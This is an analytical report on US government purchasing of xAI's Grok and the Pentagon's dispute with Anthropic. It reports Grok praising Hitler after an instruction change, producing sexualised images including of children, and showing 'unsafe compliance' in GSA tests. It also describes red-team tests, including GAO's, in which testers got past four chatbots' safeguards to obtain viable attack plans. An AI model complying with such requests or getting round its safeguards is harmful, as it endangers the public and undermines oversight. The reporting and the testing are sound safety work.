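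The full agreement followed on 25 September. Each agency could buy Grok 4 and the cheaper-to-run Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 until March 2027, and xAI promised engineers and training to help agencies use the models. One payment covered any number of users at the agency, according to Carahsoft's purchase guide. When GSA announced the deal, it did not mention the July posts or any safeguard xAI had accepted because of them.

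AI companies were charging almost nothing to get their products into government offices, so Grok's low price was not a punishment for its antisemitic posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) noted that OpenAI was charging $1 per agency per year, against 28 cents a year for Grok. Google, Microsoft and Meta had also agreed to charge less than a dollar, although none of their chatbots had just praised Hitler.

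### The length of the exclusion

Grok was back on the Schedule about seven weeks after the posts and had its governmentwide agreement about eleven weeks after them. It was off the Schedule for less time than these figures suggest, because it was still listed when xAI made its announcement on 14 July.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The posts (8 July) | Grok back on sale through GSA (29 August) | 52 |
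| xAI's announcement that agencies could buy through GSA (14 July) | Grok back on sale through GSA (29 August) | 46 |
| The posts (8 July) | The $0.42 agreement (25 September) | 79 |
| Anthropic's $1 agreement (12 August) | The $0.42 agreement (25 September) | 44 |

The exact date of the removal is uncertain. Grok was off the Schedule for about six and a half weeks if it was removed immediately after 14 July, or about two weeks if it was removed just before reporters noticed in mid-August. The most useful comparison for judging how far this set xAI back is with Anthropic, a rival that wanted the same kind of deal. xAI signed a little over six weeks after Anthropic, and blaming even that delay on the removal means assuming that the two companies would otherwise have signed at the same time.

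Grok was priced at 42 cents an agency, so the delay mattered less for revenue than for customers' habits. An agency that had spent August setting up Claude or ChatGPT might not bother with a third chatbot in October. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reported that on the day of the September agreement Grok was still missing from USAi, where its main rivals were all available, even though it had returned to the Schedule. The Pentagon contract, which had a much higher ceiling, stayed in place throughout.

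### Objections in Congress

Democrats in Congress objected to both buyers. Ten House members led by Laura Friedman of California wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). They asked whether Musk could alter the government version of Grok on his own, what would prevent unauthorised changes, and whether the department had audited the model for the risk of similar posts. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer condemned the contract on the Senate floor.

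In the letter, the lawmakers reasoned that if one man could change Grok's answers to the public over a weekend, he might also be able to change its answers to the armed forces. This was a better argument to put to a purchasing officer than the offensiveness of the posts, because it concerned the reliability of the product the Pentagon was buying. But it depended on whether xAI controlled the government version's instructions in the same way as those of the chatbot on X, which nobody outside had established.

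On 25 July Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to GSA. They worried that agencies might adopt Grok without the legally required privacy and cybersecurity procedures, and that the government was favouring a product that would enrich Musk. They asked for GSA's communications with xAI, the full history of the vanished GitHub page, and the financial disclosures of everyone at GSA evaluating xAI's models, according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*. Garcia and Lynch may have overstated the cybersecurity concern, since AI tools do not always have to go through FedRAMP. More than 30 advocacy groups argued that Grok broke the administration's own rules on ideological neutrality.

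Warren wrote to the Pentagon on 10 September. She raised concerns about the posts and about Musk's access to sensitive contracting information during his time in government, and asked who would be accountable if Grok failed. She asked for answers by 24 September. GSA announced its own agreement with xAI on 25 September.

These members belonged to the minority party in both chambers and could do little beyond asking questions. Six months later, in a letter to Hegseth about a reported deal to let Grok into classified systems, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had ever put the model through the test and evaluation typical of its other purchases.

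### Punishment overruled, or a pause for tests

Grok's removal from the Schedule is fairly certain. WIRED's sources and the archived Carahsoft page both support it, and Gruenbaum could hardly have asked staff to put Grok "back" if it had never been there. GSA's statement that absence was not exclusion does not contradict this, because it referred to models missing from the agency's new platform and deals. The agency avoided saying whether it had withdrawn a model it already sold. The reason for the removal is much less certain, because the explanation rests on what two unnamed people believed.

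Other reasons are possible. Engadget pointed out that the approval seemed to stall after Trump and Musk quarrelled, and GSA officials might have hesitated to do business with the president's new enemy. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the quarrel broke out in early June, yet GSA approved xAI's terms on 26 June and the Pentagon announced its award in July. Officials might also have been reacting to the letters from Congress or to bad press more than to the posts themselves. That would still count as a penalty for the lapse, since there would have been far less to complain about without the posts.

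If the posts were the reason Grok was delisted, one reading is that officials punished xAI and the White House overruled them. Some GSA staff had doubted Grok from the beginning, and the posts would have given them an argument their superiors could not easily dismiss. The email supports this reading because Gruenbaum cited the White House as his reason for relisting Grok and did not mention test results in the lines WIRED published.

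The other reading is that GSA paused, tested the model and was satisfied. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, described the testing around the end of July in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. A team would first run Grok with no system prompt to see how it behaved in a neutral setting, then with a system prompt, and then with a "negative" one, presumably to provoke bad behaviour. GSA could use Grok 3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it did not need the version on X. After the tests, a safety board would decide whether Grok 3 and Grok 4, considered together, met its standards.

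That was a sensible test for this lapse. If xAI's explanation was right, the fault lay in Grok's instructions rather than the underlying model, and an agency that wrote its own instructions might never see anything similar. But three ordinary-sounding lines of instructions were enough to make Grok echo neo-Nazis, so an agency would also want to know how easily a careless or malicious instruction could do it again. Running the model with a hostile prompt tests for this directly, though it cannot show whether xAI will be more careful with its next update.

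In September an unnamed GSA official told FedScoop that the safety team had tried to reproduce the reported behaviour in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer reviewed the results and decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, the official said, and monitoring was continuing.

This account does not quite match what GSA sold. The official reported a favourable decision only on Grok 4, but GSA had also put Grok 3 back on sale in August. The September agreement left out Grok 3, which would make sense if it had done badly in testing, but added Grok 4 Fast, which the official did not list among the models tested. Warren's 2026 letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that GSA and other agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety, although those concerns may have come from testing after the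 agreement.

The two readings are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. GSA withdrew Grok because of the posts while its safety team reviewed it, the White House had it relisted before the results were in, and Grok 4 then passed the tests in time for the September agreement. On this account, GSA, unlike the Pentagon, can be said to have known about the lapse and been concerned by it, at least for a few weeks, but the concerned officials did not have the final say over the list.

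The dates of the test results would show how much the White House's intervention mattered. If the chief data officer's staff had already approved Grok 4 when Gruenbaum wrote his email, the White House only sped up the paperwork for that model. If they approved it in September, GSA put Grok back on sale to the whole government before it knew whether the model was fit to use.

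## Whether federal agencies use Grok once it is approved

An agency may use Grok once GSA has listed it or a security office has cleared it to hold certain data, but approval doesn't mean that staff are working with it. At 42 cents an agency, Grok makes commercial sense for xAI only if staff get used to the chatbot and their agencies later pay for more. An agency that distrusts xAI can leave Grok unused without canceling anything. Grok was off GSA's list for a few weeks at most, but xAI's lapses could still have hurt its business by keeping use low.

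### The image scandal and the warnings inside government

xAI had a second major lapse in January 2026, when Grok's image tools flooded X with sexualised pictures. In a March letter to Hegseth, Warren cited researchers' estimates that the tools had made over three million such pictures, and that over 23,000 of them showed children. State attorneys general and US allies opened investigations. Musk announced that month that xAI would limit the tools to paying customers.

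Refusing to sexualise children is a basic precaution for an image generator, so this was plainly a safety lapse. But because the victims were third parties, the pollution studies suggest that an agency using Grok to summarise documents would have kept using it.

Some officials already distrusted Grok for other reasons. In late February, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) revealed that a GSA team studying AI had sent the agency's leaders a report on the model's safety problems. The team found that Grok was too ready to do dangerous things when asked, and that the failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". An unguarded configuration is presumably one without an agency's own instructions and filters, like the run with no system prompt that GSA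 had planned the previous summer. If so, the finding is compatible with GSA's earlier decision that Grok 4 was fit for use within its guidelines, but each agency would have to supply the safeguards.

Grok was also still missing from USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. GSA officials had received orders to put xAI's logo on the site, and the logo went up, but the site offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok on the Schedule.

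The Pentagon already had doubts about Grok. In November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of several language models. The NSA concluded that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not, which discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok. People familiar with that decision said that the sources of Grok's training data were hard to trace, its guardrails were weak, and xAI had done too little red-teaming. More recent government testing found Grok unusually susceptible to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model relies on.

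Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in mid-February. His team had sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met the government's ethical standards. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this and referred the newspaper to a post praising his team.

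These accounts are the best evidence that safety concerns kept some federal staff away from Grok. But the NSA reviewed Grok eight months before it praised Hitler, so any reluctance the review caused was not a response to those posts, let alone to the images. Officials were assessing the product as a careful buyer would even without a scandal. Several of their concerns were also about harm to the customer, since a poisoned or insecure model endangers the agency that relies on it.

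### The agreement on classified systems

Despite the warnings, the Pentagon's leaders agreed with xAI to allow Grok in classified systems, Axios reported on 23 February, four days before the Journal's report. The department said little in public about why. In a statement to the Journal that did not address the warnings, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said he looked forward to Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work.

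The Journal reported two more practical attractions. xAI had accepted any lawful use of its model, which Anthropic had refused to do, and officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Grok's readiness to comply, which worried GSA's team, may be part of the reason it does this well.

The Pentagon had few alternatives then. Google and OpenAI had approval only for unclassified work, and the department was in open dispute with Anthropic, whose model it had relied on. Its leniency towards xAI therefore fits the studies of defence fraud. The shortage did not last long, since by May xAI was one of seven companies deploying on the classified networks.

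In her letter of 15 March, Warren requested a copy of the agreement and gave Hegseth until 30 March to reply. She asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI fix the problems that GSA, the NSA and Johnson's team had raised, whether Grok would go into critical operational systems, and what would prevent it from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. Most of her questions concerned harm to the Pentagon itself, such as leaks of military secrets. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google's search results in 2025, which gives a department that handles classified information more reason to worry than anything Grok posted on X.

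### Reuters' count of federal uses

Every year, federal agencies publish a use-case inventory, a list of what they use AI for. In May 2026, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* reviewed the 2025 inventories and found more than 400 uses for which the agency had named a vendor. Only three involved xAI or Grok. OpenAI's technology accounted for 234, counting uses of Microsoft's Copilot, which is based on it. Products from Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for 33, and Claude accounted for 26.

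The inventory's section on more ambitious projects contained three references to Grok, all to limited tests or pilots. These were at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at the Election Assistance Commission, which said its evaluation was continuing. Reuters also found staff at the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services using Grok for simple tasks such as first drafts and social media posts. It is not clear whether the three references include these uses.

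Agencies often left the vendor's name blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, so Reuters' figures cover only about one in nine. If the unnamed vendors had the same shares as the named ones, there would be about 27 uses of Grok and some 2,100 of OpenAI's technology. Each use is a single entry, which may describe one office's experiment or a chatbot for a whole department. Grok was mostly in pilots, but this does not set it far apart, because nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage Brookings could determine were in a pilot or had not yet reached deployment.

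The inventories may undercount Grok in particular. They leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Musk had led. DOGE promoted Grok inside the government and told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it before the department had approved it. The inventories also omit the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

They cover 2025, so they cannot show how agencies reacted to the image scandal of January 2026. At most, they can show whether agencies avoided Grok because of the Hitler posts or anything else they heard about it that year.

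### Why so few agencies chose Grok

Grok went on sale later than its rivals. GSA added Claude to the Schedule on 5 August 2025 and put Grok back on sale on 29 August, which left 148 days of the year for Claude and 124 for Grok. If uses of both models had built up at the same steady rate from those dates, Grok would have had about 22 uses to Claude's 26. The delay therefore explains little of the gap, unless agencies started using Claude much earlier, as some may have done through their cloud accounts. The posts probably caused part of the delay.

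Microsoft's position in government offices explains much of OpenAI's lead. An agency that already uses Word and Outlook can add Copilot without choosing a new supplier, and the Office of Personnel Management told Reuters that Copilot was its most used AI tool. Anthropic has no office software to bundle Claude with, yet agencies reported almost nine times as many uses of Claude as of Grok.

Missing security authorisations better explain that gap. In May 2026, xAI had only recently begun seeking FedRAMP High, the authorisation for sensitive civilian data, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. Without that authorisation, many agencies could try Grok on harmless material but could not easily use it for their real work. The department said it was "proud to sponsor Grok", but three of its IT staff told Reuters they were not aware of anyone there using it.

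A Pentagon source also told Reuters that many staff preferred Grok's competitors because they thought those models were better. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers used Gemini for analysis and Claude for coding, writing and research, and generally did not use Grok, which the source called "just not the best model out there". Gregory Allen, who previously worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that Grok and Claude were not peers in all the capabilities that matter to the department. The inventories do not include DARPA, so its engineers' preferences do not directly explain the count, but civilian staff were choosing among the same models.

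None of the officials Reuters quoted mentioned the Hitler posts or the sexualised images. That is only weak evidence that the lapses made no difference, because employees explaining why they chose software may discuss its quality without listing every doubt. The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok-powered product in April 2026, and a person familiar with the bid said the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. These could have concerned safety, security or accuracy.

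Missing authorisations and weaker performance probably account for most of Grok's low use, and safety concerns for some of it. The Journal's sources tied safety directly to Grok's absence from USAi and to the reluctance of parts of the Pentagon. Keeping Grok off USAi may have reduced its use elsewhere too, since federal employees went there to try out models. But the concerns were mostly about how Grok behaved in government tests, and poor results there would have put off a careful agency even without Grok's posts on X.

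### GenAI.mil and America.gov

Grok has since gained two much larger groups of potential users. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, with Gemini as its first model. Later that month the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, signed an agreement to add Grok. The department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave early 2026 as the target. Grok arrived on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

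That was about eight months after the agreement. ChatGPT was also delayed. The Pentagon announced in February that it would join the platform, and it went live on the same day as Grok. Breaking Defense (2026) had described Grok in February as though it was already on the platform, and Reuters made a similar assumption in May. Anyone relying on announcements would have thought that military users had Grok months before they did.

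The delay gave Gemini a long head start. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience in June that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December, and by June GenAI.mil had 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The platform had attracted more than 1.7 million people by the time Grok joined, according to the Department of War.

The department said that adding Grok would make staff more productive and prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Its examples of what Grok could do were routine tasks, such as market research for purchasing staff and managing supplies. A buyer worried about dependence has a reason to keep a supplier it thinks less of, because it can switch to that supplier if its preferred one raises prices or refuses a job. The department had just had such a dispute with Anthropic, which is why Claude never joined the platform.

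The December announcement promised staff live information from X, but the August release did not mention it, so the feature may have been dropped. The department did not explain the difference. If officials dropped the feed because they feared data poisoning, xAI made a real concession on safety.

GenAI.mil could provide a much cleaner test than the inventories. ChatGPT and Grok became available to the same 3 million military and civilian staff on the same day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Both had clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. If staff used ChatGPT far more, a late start or missing authorisation could not explain the difference. It would still be hard to tell whether they used it more because they thought Grok was unsafe, because they thought Grok was worse, or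 because they already used ChatGPT at home.

The published figures do not allow that comparison. In September, a senior official said that GenAI.mil had seen more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is at least a few hundred thousand more than had ever used the platform when Grok arrived. But the total covers every model, so the new users may have come for ChatGPT or Gemini and never opened Grok.

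The other audience is the general public. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told CNBC that Gemini and Grok power the chatbot. Google confirmed its involvement. How much of the work each model does is not known, and Grok's share could be small.

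Even a small share would be surprising if buyers with public-facing products are the most sensitive to a chatbot's record. A government would especially not want Grok to insult a citizen asking about a passport. GSA runs the site, and its staff had warned of Grok's tendency towards unsafe compliance only seven months earlier. The government seems to have relied on restricting what the chatbot would discuss. On the first day, the chatbot told the Associated Press that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, contradicting Trump. It began refusing political questions while he was still speaking at the launch. Restrictions like these could also prevent some of the behaviour seen in July 2025, at no cost to xAI.

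### Purchases that skip review

Officials can act on a supplier's safety record only if someone looks at it before the purchase. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, and found that this often doesn't happen in city governments. In a full procurement process, a city publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract, which gives officials several chances to ask about safety, but many AI purchases skip those steps.

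The most common reason is price. Employees can buy what they like with a government purchasing card below a certain sum, which varies by city. One procurement director explained that these thresholds triage risk by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. That works reasonably well for office furniture, but it exempts free chatbots, cheap subscriptions and donated software, however much damage they could do. In one city, an IT leader often learned of such purchases only afterwards. An employee there had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker.

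Cities also "piggyback" on a contract another government has already negotiated with the supplier. This saves time but often leaves them no chance to add their own terms. Some cities had written new clauses requiring AI suppliers to report on their testing or prepare for incidents, but these clauses did not apply to products bought by the shorter routes. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free tools. Even a full review could miss obvious dangers. One team bought a chatbot without discussing whether it might give residents wrong information.

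Federal agencies follow different rules, and seven cities are a small sample, chosen partly through the researchers' contacts. But Grok reached federal agencies by a similar route, at a nominal price and on terms that GSA had already negotiated. GSA did test the model centrally, which is more than many cities did, so an agency could reasonably have assumed that someone else had checked it. The inventories suggest that agencies' own checks were often incomplete. In 2025, agencies identified 445 high-impact uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing the risks.

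### A fault all the suppliers share

A buyer that does check may find that the alternatives have the same problem. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by asking for help with terrorist attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reported that all four produced usable plans in under 12 hours, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each model's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the testers got around them with common techniques. GAO then confirmed with experts that the attacks could have worked.

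GAO's results would give an agency no reason to drop Grok for one of the other three models. GAO withheld the name of the model behind each result, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so an agency could not tell which was the worst. The names would not have helped much, because GAO ran only one test per model and did not give all four the same task. Anthropic objected to the comparison. One model might have complied after a few prompts and another only after hundreds, and both would have counted as failures. All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests.

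The NSA's review was more useful to a buyer than GAO's tests because it compared the models and found problems in Grok that Claude did not have. Parts of the Pentagon acted on it. But the review was classified, so a company or city government choosing between the same models could not have consulted it. GAO published its findings, but no agency could have worked out from them which supplier to switch to. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, responded by calling on Congress to act.

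## Federal rules for AI suppliers and the exclusion of Anthropic

Buyers punish suppliers only for what the buyers consider faults. Since July 2025 the federal government has had written rules on political bias in the language models it buys. In February 2026 the Pentagon also treated a supplier's refusal to allow all lawful military uses of its model as a fault. Anthropic refused that term, which xAI had accepted, and the government penalised Anthropic faster and more severely than it had penalised xAI for Grok's praise of Hitler.

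### The order on ideological neutrality

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok's posts. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow its "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be neutral, meaning its developer must not manipulate its answers to favour an ideology, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

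In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. It instructed them to write the principles into their contracts, collect basic documents from suppliers, such as the model's acceptable-use policy, and give staff a way to report answers that seemed to break the principles.

Truthfulness is much easier to check than neutrality. An official can ask a model several hundred questions with known answers and count the errors, but people who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are neutral. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually.

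The order addresses whether a model's output is accurate and free of ideology, so it does little to stop a model from helping someone plan a bombing. Separate OMB rules cover high-impact uses of AI, but agencies have often not completed the required paperwork.

### GSA's contract clause

On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have had to insert in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft set requirements on where models came from, intellectual property, the use of data and performance, and would have overridden any other contract terms on AI, including the seller's own licence. It would also have given the government the right to use the system for any lawful government purpose. Under these terms, a developer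 could not have relied on its usage policy to stop an agency from using the system lawfully.

GSA's draft AI clause appeared a week after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called it. The clause would have applied the Pentagon's central demand in that dispute to civilian purchases.

GSA twice changed how strictly it planned to enforce neutrality. In March it wanted contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model followed the principles. In June it dropped the reference to efforts, so contractors would have had to ensure compliance, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. Read literally, the June wording would have put a supplier in breach for a single slanted answer among millions. The June version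 no longer mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion, but it listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, such as the choice of training data and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

Suppliers objected that they could not keep such a promise. Suppose an agency buys a data platform from Palantir that runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Palantir did not train the model and cannot guarantee that it is politically neutral. The model's publisher may have no contract with the government and may never see the government's data. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and Nvidia warned that it would exclude open models from federal contracts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop commercial developers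 from having staff review content.

GSA issued the clause around the end of September as a deviation, which let contracting officers use it immediately while formal rulemaking continued. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. They must also hand over documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles if the government asks, although GSA removed the list of principles.

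The finished clause is more precise about data. It protects information about the context in which the government uses a model, even when no single record reveals anything sensitive. For instance, a supplier might learn from thousands of individually harmless queries that an agency was preparing an investigation. Will reports that Tillipman had proposed a very similar test in July, and that the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised earlier drafts, thought the new version provided a stronger foundation for protecting government data.

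The government also reserves the right to evaluate models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The right to test is valuable to a cautious buyer, but "unsolicited ideological content" is open to interpretation. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could call any content they disliked ideological and then refuse to work with the model's maker.

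### Grok under the neutrality rules

Grok should have been an early test of these rules. Its talk of "white genocide" in May 2025 was a clear example of unsolicited ideological content, and that July xAI instructed it to distrust the media, which matched Musk's own complaints. If a developer had pushed a model to the left in the same way, the officials who wrote the order would presumably have recognised the problem.

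Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, made this case to OMB. According to its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, it had sent three letters by February 2026, and more than 30 civic and public-interest organisations signed the third. That letter urged the government to bar Grok from federal systems. By then the groups were also complaining about the sexualised images of January. After The Wall Street Journal reported officials' private warnings, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that political favouritism for Musk could not replace independent testing and enforceable safeguards.

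The government's best answer is that GSA had tested Grok for systematic bias and found Grok 4 usable within its guidelines. That answers part of the objection, because the order covers the model an agency buys, not the chatbot on X. But the neutrality principle also covers what developers do to their models, and Musk could have the next version changed to suit his opinions.

OMB did not bar Grok, and the Pentagon agreed to its use on classified systems in the same month as the third letter. The new clause may not change much for xAI soon, because it applies to new contracts, and the company's existing 42-cent agreement runs until March 2027.

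The January images revealed a larger gap in the rules. Undressing children in photographs is not an expression of ideology, so a tool that did this did not violate the neutrality rules. The groups had to rely on other laws and the government's general commitments to safety.

In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to develop certifications in which AI companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, including sexual images of children, and against harmful bias and civil rights violations, including unlawful surveillance. The order also directs the state to make its own assessment when the federal government calls a company a supply-chain risk. If California carries this out, the state could fault a supplier for lacking a limit that the Pentagon would have told it to remove.

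### Anthropic's two limits

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out what happened next, mostly from facts neither side disputed. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

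These limits did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it its agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

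An any-lawful-use term leaves the law as the only limit, so its effect depends on what the law already forbids. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law was out of date. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records that reveal little about a person separately, but a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. He objected to autonomous weapons because he did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to use in them safely, and a mistake could kill people.

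Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. On 9 January, Hegseth instructed the department to make every contract for AI services permit any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that term. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering essential goods, to make it supply Claude without limits.

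Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. The Pentagon had other willing suppliers, as OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to the demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

### The order to stop using Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

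Among civilian agencies, GSA took Anthropic off both USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule the same day. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency was committed to working with AI companies "who fit the bill", according to GSA. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended, ended or refused its use within days. At the State Department, an internal message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", the president. The agencies were following an order, so their decisions are not evidence of whether their own staff distrusted Claude.

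On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. A supply-chain risk designation normally protects military systems from a supplier that might sabotage them, and the government had typically used it against foreign adversaries. The main justification for Anthropic's designation was a four-page memo that Michael had written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

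Michael was still negotiating after the designation. He emailed Amodei on the morning of 4 March to say that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Customers and resellers

The cloud companies read the formal designation as narrower than Hegseth's post. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said in early March that they would keep offering Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to pause the designation. Amazon and Google had large stakes in Anthropic to protect, and all three companies had customers whose software already depended on Claude. By continuing to sell it, they kept the ban on defence work from also cutting off Anthropic's distribution to other customers.

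Lockheed Martin gets most of its sales from the Pentagon, so keeping Claude would have risked far more business than Claude could be worth to it. The company said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look to other suppliers. It expected little disruption because it did not rely on any single model.

Trade associations whose members include the large cloud companies also supported Anthropic in court. In a brief that the district court quoted, they described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members unsure what to do about products already built with Claude's help. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic too.

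Anthropic told the district court that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Defence contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking to end it. One partner with no military connection had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, but switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

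Anthropic estimated in a finance declaration that, if the full restrictions stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent. It put the loss to its total 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be about an eighth of what it earned in the first half of the year.

These figures come from a company trying to prove serious harm, and most of them describe worries or forecasts. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave that argument little weight because she had suspended the restrictions on 26 March, so later growth could not show what would have happened if they had stayed in place. For the same reason, Anthropic's commercial success in 2026 does not prove that the blacklisting did no damage. Companies had less than four weeks to respond to the full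 set of measures.

It is fairly clear that the worried customers feared losing government work. None of the accounts in Lin's ruling describes a customer leaving because it objected to Anthropic's limits on surveillance or weapons. The customers were responding to a legal threat more than they were losing trust in Claude.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues first that elected officials should decide how the United States fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has much control over a private company's terms of service. Commanders who order a legal mission also need to know that their software will work. If planners had to check every supplier's licence for moral exceptions, they might discover a problem only in the middle of an operation.

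To support this worry, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that, according to media reports Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

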